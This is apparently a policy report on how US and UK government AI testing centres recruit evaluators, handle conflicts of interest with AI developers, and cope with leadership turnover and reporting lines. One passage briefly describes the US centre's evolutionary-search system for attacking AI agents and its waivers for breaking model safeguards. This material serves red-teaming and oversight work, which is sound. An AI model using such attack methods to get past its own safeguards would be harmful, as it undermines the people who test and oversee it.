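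New recruits have less job protection than they might expect. CAISI's notice for the Frontier Assessment job allows for a trial year. When deciding whether to keep the employee, NIST can consider the agency's needs and the "efficiency of the Federal service" as well as the employee's performance. The job ends automatically after that year unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest", so a good evaluator could lose the job because nobody signed the certificate. The notice also requires a drug test and annual disclosure of financial interests, which deter some candidates but are predictable.

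The cuts may have made government work less attractive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that applications to the Department of Veterans Affairs had fallen by 50% in a year and that some agencies were struggling to find enough applicants. This is weak evidence about AI evaluators, because nurses have different alternatives from machine-learning engineers and an agency that advertises fewer jobs will receive fewer applications. Still, a candidate who is giving up most of their income has little reason to accept a high risk of dismissal as well.

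### What attracts people despite the pay

Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining UK AISI as chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argues that coordination on AI is important and under-resourced, and that other technical people should consider making the same move. The need for coordination is a reason to work for a government in particular, since a company can't coordinate its competitors.

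UK AISI also advertises early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. University researchers can seldom offer their staff early access, and people at a developer have it only for their own company's models. An evaluator at a government centre can compare unreleased models from several companies. This access depends on developers' willingness to share, so a centre that loses it will probably find it harder to recruit.

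The US centre's San Francisco office helps it recruit because it is close to the companies that employ the people it wants, and engineers who live there can join without moving. But according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the work is in person, with exceptions only for some forms of engagement. UK AISI lets staff work partly from home and, for some jobs, from government offices in six other cities.

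### Why Britain has found it easier

The American centre pays its most senior staff about as much as UK AISI does and its most junior staff more, so salaries do not explain UK AISI's larger staff. The allowance was probably still essential in Britain. Without it, the institute's most senior engineers would earn £74,605, and its junior ones would earn less than researchers at the Alan Turing Institute. The allowance brought British pay up to the American level, so a similar allowance would help the US centre only if Congress let total pay exceed the current ceiling.

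UK AISI's bigger budget clearly matters. Mint's September 2026 opinion article *AI oversight* puts it at about £66 million a year. The institute can advertise jobs at five levels of seniority and give researchers support staff and computing. Staff numbers partly reflect how many posts each government funds, so they do not prove that any single post is easier to fill in London. The Indian Express described recruitment as a challenge there too.

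The hiring rules differ most clearly on nationality. UK AISI can recruit an American, an Indian or a German for most technical work, while the US centre can hire only the American. The effect is likely to be large because specialists in this field often move between countries, though neither centre's headcount shows how many people it gained or lost as a result.

Political support makes a job at UK AISI look more secure. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A month earlier, the government had appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and a security adviser to its AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung was already the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to the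 Prime Minister. The US centre still has no law establishing it. Transformer suggested that such a law could help the centre attract talent by making it more stable. This would cost far less than competing on pay, but it would not protect individual employees in their trial year.

The US centre has a better reputation than its size suggests. Transformer reported in July that the centre was widely thought to have some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. The pay ceiling and the citizenship rule did not keep these people away. The British advantage therefore most likely comes from a combination of more funded posts, open nationality rules and dependable political support, with the pay allowance needed to compete at all.

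### Vacancies and departures

The US centre currently has little chance to test how attractive its jobs are, because NIST's careers page marks all six of its teams as "not hiring at this time". NIST last edited the page on 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, and gives no reason. The notices may be older, since the edit coincided with the change from "AI" to "SI" on NIST's website. The obvious explanation is a shortage of money, since Congress has not yet funded the 34 new posts, but the centre may simply have filled the several jobs it advertised earlier in the year, including CAISI's post in agent security.

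The hiring pause complicates Kratsios's account, whatever the reason for it. Pay can explain why good candidates refuse offers, but a team that isn't hiring makes none. A pause also shrinks a team quickly when staff are on short terms. If people stay for two years on average and the centre hires nobody for six months, it loses seven or eight of its 30 or so technical staff.

People have been leaving the centre, though the number is unclear. The Associated Press mentioned departures in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) but did not count them. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. If all three do technical work, they make up about a tenth of the technical team.

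The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still recruiting in October 2026, when its job board had eight listings, including one for a senior software engineer for chemistry and biology. At least four of the listings, including one for a research director, only invited expressions of interest, so there were fewer than eight actual vacancies. The institute already had a research director in June, when it also listed Irving as chief scientist. Its careers page now calls Irving the former chief scientist, so the institute has to replace leaders as well as junior staff.

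Work pressure may be one reason why people leave. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several UK AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress. The intense schedule for testing unreleased models and worries about the technology had lowered morale, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. The account relies on unnamed sources and gives no resignation rate, but it suggests that people who accept lower pay because they believe in the mission can also be worn out by it, especially when a small team has to finish its tests before a developer's release date.

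## Hiring from the companies being tested

The people best able to test a frontier model have often helped a developer build one. They may still own shares in that developer, and because centres often hire for a fixed term, they may soon be looking for work there. Either tie gives an evaluator a financial reason to judge the developer's model leniently, even if they never act on it. But a centre that rejected everyone with these ties would lose many of the candidates who know how developers train models and where the faults tend to be.

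### What American law forbids

The main American rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code (2009), *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. It bars federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Advice and recommendations count as taking part, so an evaluator who only comments on a colleague's draft report could break the law. The employee's interests include those of a spouse or minor child, and those of any company with which the employee is negotiating about a job. A wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

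A test of one company's model, under an agreement with that company, is almost certainly a "particular matter". It is less clear whether an evaluator with shares in Anthropic may test a model from OpenAI, since a bad result for one company could help the other. The government's ethics office explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that an interest disqualifies an employee only if it has a close causal link to the matter. The effect on a rival is probably too remote in most cases, but the link is closer when a report compares both companies' models, because the report then covers the company whose shares the evaluator holds.

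The official responsible for appointing the employee can grant a written waiver in advance if the employee fully discloses the interest and it is too small to affect their integrity. Members of the public can request a copy of the waiver. A general exemption also covers small holdings of publicly traded shares. The Office of Government Ethics raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). This exemption could help someone with a few shares in Microsoft or Google's parent company, but not someone with shares in a private company.

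Prosecutors seldom use the statute. By August, the page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* from TRAC, which collects federal enforcement data, listed two prosecutions across the whole government for fiscal 2026. The low number could mean that employees take advice and avoid violations, or that nobody notices most violations.

### Selling the shares

An employee can end the conflict by selling the shares, but may then owe a lot of tax. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets the employee defer capital gains tax. One purpose of the scheme, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, is "attracting and retaining highly qualified personnel". The employee must get the certificate before selling, then reinvest the money within 60 days in US government bonds or diversified funds.

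Suppose an engineer bought shares for $100,000 that are now worth $1 million. At the top federal rate of 20%, the tax on the $900,000 gain is $180,000, almost a year's pay at the top of the US centre's scale. With a certificate, the engineer can defer all of the tax.

The certificate would help many people from AI companies much less, because it covers only capital gains and they received their shares as pay. In one example in the regulations, a Commerce Department employee has to sell shares he acquired through stock options. He can't get a certificate because the gain counts as ordinary income. In a letter about a similar case, the Office of Government Ethics wrote that it had no legal power to extend the relief to compensation.

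A conscientious recruit who sells everything before starting work gets no relief, because only serving employees and their families qualify and the certificate can't cover a past sale. Part-time advisers with the status of "special government employee" do not qualify at all.

Shares in a private company are harder to sell than publicly traded shares because the owner usually has to wait for a sale organised by the company or get its permission to sell to an outside investor. A developer can therefore influence when an evaluator who owns its shares becomes free to test its models.

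Employees cannot sell shares that have not vested, meaning shares they have not yet earned the right to keep, and they usually lose them if they leave early. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Coxon did not join a testing centre, but a researcher who joined one on the same terms would have no financial stake in Anthropic, having given up valuable equity.

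### One recusal in a team of 25

A researcher with unvested shares in one developer might join a centre of 25 people, roughly what the US centre's $10 million pays for. If she gives up the shares, her financial interest ends, but *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, still applies. For a year after leaving the company, she should normally stay out of any matter involving it if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, unless the agency decides that it needs her enough to let her take part. If the company lets her keep the shares and they continue to vest, the criminal statute applies until she can sell them, which could be her whole time at the centre.

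In both cases she starts by recusing herself from testing that developer's models. If five developers each account for a fifth of the testing, the centre loses a fifth of one person's time, or 0.8% of its total capacity.

That average greatly understates the problem, because her colleagues can't all do her job. Suppose that five of the 25 are research engineers who build test environments, and that one evaluation needs ten weeks of an engineer's time. Five engineers can finish in two weeks. With one recused, the other four need two and a half. If three are recused because they came from the same developer, the remaining two need five weeks, and the developer may want to release its model in three. If the centre has only two specialists in a field such as chemistry, recusing both would stop the work unless another agency could lend someone.

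The burden is greatest for tests of the developer with the most former employees at the centre. The researcher also can't test the models she knows best. The centre still benefits from her general skill when she tests other companies' models, but not from her knowledge of her old employer's weak points.

Departing staff add to the recusals. If staff stay for two years on average, 12 or 13 of the 25 leave each year. If each of them spends two months negotiating a job with a developer, about two people at any time can't work on at least one company's models. A centre that relies on short appointments always has to plan for these recusals.

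### Rules for people who leave

A related statute, section 207, restricts American evaluators' contact with the government after they leave. Former employees may never represent a new employer before the government on a specific matter they handled personally. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on anything for one year.

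These limits apply only to lobbying, so an evaluator can still take a job with a developer and help it prepare for the centre's next test. The evaluator may also remember the centre's private test tasks. Confidentiality rules forbid sharing them, but a cautious centre might still replace the tasks, which would take a lot of staff time.

Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, civil servants may need permission, for up to two years after leaving, to accept outside work. Junior staff have to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer. Someone who had tested the company's models would probably meet that condition. The government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but it has little power over someone who ignores these restrictions.

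The EU's Staff Regulations also set a two-year period, during which former officials must report any new job. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Serving officials may not handle a matter in which a personal or financial interest could impair their independence. This is especially important at the AI Office, where an evaluation could lead to a fine.

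### Who has moved

Several senior staff at the centres came from AI developers, including Geoffrey Irving at UK AISI and Paul Christiano, who joined the US centre in 2024. The administration removed Collin Burns as the US centre's director in April 2026, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

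These moves show that people had an opportunity to favour a past or future employer, but not that anyone did. To check for bias, a centre could give the same transcripts to evaluators with and without ties to the developer, hide the company's name where possible, and compare their judgements. Comparing published reports would be much less informative, because teams often choose different tasks, as they did with o1.

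Christiano's appointment caused the best-known dispute over a hire at the US centre, and the dispute had little to do with shares. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign over his expected appointment, and that they feared his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and longtermism gives priority to humanity's long-term future. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, one of whom said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

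The US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety in April 2024 to design and run tests, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano* (2024). Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. The evidence for a staff revolt is weak, since an Ars Technica article reposted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* described the staff objections to his appointment as rumours and the VentureBeat report as controversial.

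If the report was right, the critics feared that an evaluator would take speculative dangers too seriously, rather than be too lenient. Selling shares would not address that concern, and conflict-of-interest law does not cover beliefs. The law can also miss indirect ties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) alleged that an adviser in Biden's White House hired staff with links to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, and that these staff then pushed for policies Anthropic supported. The allegation does not concern the testing centre, and shared opinions could explain the staff's conduct as well as money could.

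### Capture or competence

Critics of hiring from developers worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. An evaluator could contribute to this without falsifying anything, by accepting the company's explanation for an odd result or deciding against another two weeks of manual testing when the developer is in a hurry. Bias in such choices is hard to detect because fair evaluators sometimes make the same ones. Even an evaluator who has sold all their shares in the developer could be swayed by friendships and shared habits of thought.

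Some incentives work against leniency, however. Developers hire people to find faults in their own models, so an evaluator who finds a serious fault demonstrates their skill to a future employer. Some people also leave a company because they distrust it. Coxon would be unlikely to flatter Anthropic, and a centre that hired someone like him might worry more about hostility than leniency.

One argument for hiring from the companies is that testers without their expertise would miss too much. Christiano pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who understands that method well can better judge when a model that refuses a task is still able to do it.

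This is a good reason to hire some former developers, but not to fill every post with them. A biologist can write a marking scheme without having worked at OpenAI, and a security agency can judge whether a cyber task is realistic. People can also gain relevant experience outside the developers. After leaving OpenAI and before joining the government, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and launched a project there to evaluate frontier models. That project is now part of METR, an independent testing organisation. A few years in a nonprofit or university can keep someone's skills current while their ties to a developer weaken.

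### What could reduce the risk

Mixed teams are the most practical protection. A former employee can help design general methods, while someone without ties to the developer runs the tests and signs off on the results. UK AISI also approves the experiments before a model arrives, which helps. But mixed teams need at least two capable people in each field, so a centre with 25 staff will struggle to arrange them for every evaluation.

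Disclosure takes little extra work, since staff at the US centre already report their financial interests every year, which lets ethics officials spot conflicts. But ordinary employees' reports are usually confidential, so readers of an evaluation can't tell who had to step aside. The centre could publish the number of recusals for each evaluation, and whether anyone worked under a waiver, without naming junior staff.

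A ban on joining any developer for a year would address the hope of a future job more directly, but it would be expensive for evaluators. An engineer who leaves a $1 million job for a two-year tour already gives up about $1.6 million. If she then had to spend a year at an ordinary software company on $250,000, she would lose another $750,000, raising the total cost of the tour by almost half. Limiting the ban to companies whose models she had tested would hardly reduce that cost, since evaluators at a small centre may test every company's models. For the US centre, a general ban would probably hurt recruitment more than it would help independence. A narrower rule could let evaluators join a developer but bar them from working on its dealings with the centre for a year.

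Outside reviewers can check the centre's tests without adding to its permanent staff. They need to see the transcripts and test settings, because a finished report can't show the leads that the evaluators dropped. Another government's testing centre or a security agency with its own specialists would be well placed to do this. The centre could also use reviewers from universities or nonprofits, but many of them hope to work for a developer one day, so it would have to ask them the same questions about shares and job offers.

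## Leadership turnover at the US centre and its effects

The US centre went more than 14 months without a permanent director before Collin Burns took over. He lasted four days, and his successor resigned after three months. Under the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules, Burns could probably have stayed on while keeping out of matters involving Anthropic, his former employer, for a year.

### Who has led the centre

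Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to President Biden, became the centre's first director in February 2024. Under her, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), just over two weeks after President Trump took office.

It is unclear who ran the centre for the next 14 months. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the chief of staff, Andrew Kane, as the centre's representative and mentioned no director, permanent or acting.

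Burns started on 20 April 2026. By the end of that week the Commerce Department had replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later the centre still had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from the Associated Press.

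| Period | Head | Status | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | Permanent | About 12 months |
| 5 February 2025 to 20 April 2026 | Unclear | Interim | 439 days |
| 20 to 23 April 2026 | Collin Burns | Permanent | 4 days |
| 23 April to 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall | Permanent when he started, temporary according to a later official account | 88 days |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman | Acting, while also running NIST | 111 days by 8 November |

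Between Kelly's departure and 8 November 2026, the centre had a permanent director for about three of the 21 months, or 14% of the time. If Fall was only a temporary director, the share is below 1%.

NIST was also short of permanent leaders. Its director left in January 2025, and Craig Burkhardt, the deputy director, filled in until Raman took office on 30 June 2026. The centre and its parent agency therefore had permanent heads at the same time for only 20 days. In June 2025, *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025) also listed an acting chief financial officer and an acting chief counsel. A testing centre needs the first office for its budget and the second for its agreements with developers.

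### Why Burns and Fall left

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and one source said some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance. The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. According to MeriTalk, the company had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

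The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said the department was grateful to Burns but had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still in the onboarding process, which could easily describe someone's first week at work. The accounts differ mainly over who made the decision. If the Post is right, the department hired a director and the White House overruled it within days, so future candidates would have to ask whether the department can protect them from being removed.

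Before he lost the post, Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for it, according to Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. Other researchers at AI developers who are offered a similar stint in government now have to consider the risk of giving up equity and being out of work a week later.

The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure without explaining it, according to Johnson in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks.

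Some of the evidence supports the official. Fall had been a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), so he was an obvious choice when Burns left. Raman had been in office for less than three weeks when the resignation became public, so he must have started looking at candidates almost immediately. But in April the department announced Fall as the "next Director" without mentioning an interim arrangement. It may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing story that week, or it may have thought of the explanation later. The public evidence doesn't settle the question.

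The official's account reflects almost as badly on the department as an unexplained resignation would. If the account is true, officials knew from April that they needed a permanent director and had not found one more than six months later.

SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. The three departures spanned closer to a year and a half, and Kelly's, which followed a change of president, was much less unusual than the other two.

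### Work that continued without a director

The centre did substantial work during its longest vacancy. In September 2025, NIST reported that the centre had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI to find security problems in the two companies' systems. Both companies then published descriptions of the resulting improvements. By March 2026 the centre had memoranda with three frontier developers. These gave it access to models before and after release, and waived the companies' terms of service so that its staff could try to break the safeguards.

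The centre had also built an automated system for attacking AI agents. It uses an evolutionary search, generating many versions of an attack, keeping those that work best and varying them again. The centre measures a model's security by how much searching is needed to break it, which lets the centre compare American and Chinese models. A public request for information on agent security drew about 400 submissions, and the centre issued draft guidelines on automated evaluations.

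The administration developed its proposal to raise the centre's funding to $27 million while the centre had no permanent director, so the vacancy did not prevent the centre from winning support inside the government.

The centre's small team could probably work for months without a director because the centre already had engineers, agreements with developers and a list of tasks. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, named NIST in more than 25 actions, and NIST's March presentation matched the centre's projects to items in the plan.

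Such a team has much more difficulty with decisions that the plan does not cover, such as what to do when a developer delays access or the White House wants to suppress a result. A director with a permanent title may not be able to handle them either. The centre stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026, and in the *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd asked about the reported order to stop. Fall was the director at the time, so the vacancy cannot explain the halt. Still, he was only two months into the job and in a weak position to resist the order, especially if he was just filling in.

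### How turnover could weaken the centre

The evidence that leadership turnover harmed the centre is mixed. The departures and changes in priorities are documented, but most of the links between them and the loss of a director are inferred.

NIST advertised jobs at the centre during the long vacancy, so recruitment did not depend on a permanent director. The hiring pause under Raman probably has more to do with money than with his acting status. Turnover may harm new staff more than it harms recruitment. An evaluator who started in January 2026 would already have worked under the interim leadership, Burns, Fall and Raman, and would finish the trial year in January 2027. The job then ends unless someone certifies that keeping the evaluator is in the public interest. A head who has known the evaluator for only a few months has less to base that judgement on, and running NIST as well leaves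 less time to make it.

Developers' trust in the centre could also suffer. Kelly's departure seems to have done little harm, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with the centre seven months later. Their engineers probably deal more with the centre's technical staff than with its director. The removal of Burns is more worrying because the reported reason was his connection to one of the companies the centre tests. Anthropic could reasonably wonder how the White House would treat a favourable or unfavourable result for one of its models. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic reduced the centre's access, and it had other reasons to be wary. According to SAN, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models.

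Fall's resignation came at a bad time for the budget talks. It became public two days before the July House hearing at which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Representative Jay Obernolte discussed the centre's funding. A director established in the job could have brought a costed plan, which might have helped to answer Obernolte's earlier doubts about how much the centre would need.

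As acting head, Raman also has a conflict that a separate director would not have. He is responsible for all of NIST, including the laboratories that would lose money to the centre under the House bill. He may still argue for the centre, but he is unlikely to do so as single-mindedly as someone with no other job. This is an inference from his two roles, not from any reported action.

The centre's priorities have shifted, but turnover among directors was at most a contributing factor. Trump rescinded the Biden order behind much of the centre's early work, and its staff did not get to attend the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as Axios (2025) reported. When Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the centre that June, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". By March 2026 its focus areas included spreading American AI through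 the economy and tracking competition with China. These changes came from the president and the Commerce Secretary, and a permanent director would have had to carry them out too.

The officials above the director have also changed. Lutnick invited Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre in about April 2026, according to CNA. The administration replaced Cairncross in November, Hindustan Times reported in *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Staff who had spent half a year explaining their tests to Cairncross will have to explain them again to his successor.

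Nobody has published a count of departures among the centre's own staff, but NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from April 2024, lists a seven-member leadership team that allows a partial check. Kelly has since left, and Kane now holds Mara Campbell's former job as chief of staff. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, was still at the centre in July 2026, according to Transformer. He has outlasted three directors, and his presence may be one reason the technical work held up despite the turnover.

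### Research on other federal agencies

Political scientists have studied leadership in much larger parts of the US government. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants. It used the 0 to 100 scores that George W. Bush's White House budget office gave the programmes. Results accounted for half of each score, and purpose, planning and management for the rest. Programmes run by appointees scored systematically lower. Career managers had more experience of running the bureaus and stayed longer, both of which were associated with higher scores. Appointees tended to have more education and more management experience outside government, but neither was associated with better performance.

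Lewis's results suggest that the centre would benefit from a head with experience inside the organisation and enough time to use it. Fall had plenty of experience in running government science, but only three months at the centre. The comparison is limited because the budget office graded programmes on how well officials managed them, not on whether a laboratory had measured something correctly. The centre also has only about 30 technical staff, so the director's effect could be larger or smaller than in Lewis's data. A bad director could interfere in every evaluation, while a good technical lead could make up for an absent director.

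In *Vacant Offices* (2009), the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell found that jobs in departments and executive agencies that require Senate confirmation lacked a confirmed appointee for an average of 15 to 25% of the time between 1977 and 2005. The US centre has lacked a permanent director for 86% of the time since Kelly left. O'Connell argued that vacancies delay agencies' decisions, confuse staff and make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

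Her figures cover many jobs over almost three decades, while the centre's figure covers one job over 21 months, starting with a change of president, when vacancies are common. But the centre's director does not need Senate confirmation, so the usual excuse for a long vacancy, a slow Senate, does not apply. The Commerce Department replaced Burns within a day. Federal law normally limits acting officials in Senate-confirmed posts to 210 days, but that limit does not cover the centre's director, so the department can leave Raman in both jobs indefinitely.

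*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and Lewis, examined turnover below the top leadership using personnel records covering millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. Senior career employees were more likely to leave after a presidential election, particularly at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose political outlook differed from the new president's. The centre fits this pattern, since Biden's administration set it up to work on safety and Trump's administration distrusted that mission.

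Their study also found some evidence that vacancies at the top after an election encourage lower-level executives to stay in the hope of promotion. This effect probably helps the centre very little, because both Burns and Fall came from outside it. The centre's evaluators may also react more strongly to instability than the senior career employees in the study. Many are on short appointments and can earn far more at a developer, so they have less to lose by leaving.

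All three studies find associations, which do not establish cause, and this problem is more severe in the centre's case. The centre lost a director because of the White House's dispute with Anthropic, and political caution about AI testing could have caused both the long vacancy and the halt in publication. If so, appointing a director would not by itself solve the centre's problems.

### Changes of leadership at UK AISI

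Britain also changed government soon after the Conservatives set up UK AISI in 2023. Labour won the general election in July 2024, and five months later the institute published its joint evaluation of o1 with the US centre. The new government renamed the institute but kept it in the same department.

UK AISI has also lost leaders, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Because few people can do these jobs, losing a chief scientist could easily harm the quality of the tests more than losing an administrator.

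The institute, however, has spread its leadership over more people. It has had a chair, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist and a research director, so when one leaves, several others still know the developers and the tests. It has also promoted from within, and its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, already knew the staff and the ministers. The US centre could copy this without a new law by naming a permanent deputy from its technical staff, who would stay when the director leaves. This would take up part of an evaluator's time at a centre with only $10 million a year, but the centre has already lost two directors in 2026 and may well lose another.

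## Who the US centre answers to, and why it matters

A permanent deputy could keep the US centre running between directors, but would still need to know whose instructions to follow. On paper, the head of the centre answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President. Arvind Raman has been both head of the centre and director of NIST since July, so the chain is one step shorter for now.

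In practice, a centre's reporting lines depend on who assigns the work, reads the drafts and can remove the director. The White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns in April, even though he worked for the Commerce Department. The centre is part of NIST, no law establishes it, and the Commerce Secretary changed its name and mission in 2025 just by announcing it. The Associated Press therefore overstates the centre's protection when it calls it "an independent division" of the department.

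### Independence and influence

A centre has operational independence if it can choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without approval from politicians or developers. It has influence if its findings change what officials or companies decide. A university laboratory may have complete independence but no influence because no minister reads its papers, while a White House aide may sit in on every major decision but can hardly publish a test result that embarrasses the President.

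The US highway safety agency has legal powers over carmakers, so they have to pay attention to its engineers whether or not the President does. The US centre has no such powers and depends on officials choosing to listen to it. Its place in government therefore matters more than a regulator's would.

A centre could also gain independence from developers while losing independence from politicians, or the reverse. With White House backing, the US centre could press a reluctant company harder for access, but the White House could also press the centre for a favourable report if it wanted the company to succeed.

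### What a home in NIST gives and withholds

NIST cannot fine a company or block a product, so a developer takes less risk in giving it an unreleased model. NIST's main work is measurement, so rival companies and other governments will probably accept its results more readily than those of the President's staff or an intelligence service.

NIST's place within the Commerce Department weakens this advantage. The department administers export controls and used them against Anthropic in June 2026, so a developer that trusts NIST's engineers may still worry about how the Commerce Secretary will use their results. The centre's duty to defend American technology against foreign regulation also makes it look less neutral from abroad.

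NIST cannot give the centre much rank, because NIST's own head is normally two levels below a cabinet member and is unlikely to win a dispute with the Treasury or the Pentagon. The centre also has no enforcement power. If a test showed that a model could help attackers shut down a power grid, the centre could warn the developer and other officials, but someone else would have to act. Those officials don't have to consult the centre before they decide, as the administration showed when it chose who would assess the models most useful to hackers.

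### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order deals mainly with cyber security and gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service. The table shows the parts that matter most for testing models and for the people who might test them.

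| Task | Who leads | Whom they consult | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals get cyber defences, including frontier models where appropriate | Homeland Security's cyber agency | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | 30 days |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, Homeland Security's cyber agency | 30 days |
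| Expand a federal hiring scheme for cyber specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Nobody named | 60 days |
| Develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for access | Treasury, NSA, Homeland Security's cyber agency | White House chief of staff, National Cyber Director, President's science adviser, Commerce through NIST's director | 60 days |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, President's science adviser, head of Homeland Security's cyber agency, other defence officials | 60 days |

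The order does not mention the centre. Its only mention of NIST requires the three leading agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the test and the framework. The list of officials whom the NSA's director consults on the threshold includes no one from the Commerce Department. The order doesn't specify who applies the threshold to each model, but whoever sets it largely decides which models the framework covers.

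A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets, for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

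Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The full 30 days would allow time for everything in UK AISI's 2024 scheme except the longest investigations.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Congress could still require licences, and agencies keep their existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used later that month. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers went along with the government that summer because resisting would probably have done them more harm. The framework is legally voluntary, but a company that refuses to take part has to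 consider what else the government could do to it.

There are good reasons to put the NSA in charge. The test is classified, whereas the centre leads unclassified evaluations, and NSA specialists know how real attackers break into networks. They had already helped review the transcripts of o1's cyber tests in 2024. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't affect the centre's work on biological and chemical weapons. But agencies must carry out the order with the funds Congress has already given them.

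### The confidential framework

The agencies met or nearly met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Five weeks later the White House had not published it. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part.

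This secrecy makes it hard to tell how much of the testing the centre does, but it is probably more than the order suggests. CNA reported in October that the centre plays a role in the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". He added that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important. Raman's two jobs also help the centre, because agencies that consult NIST's director are now consulting the centre's head too.

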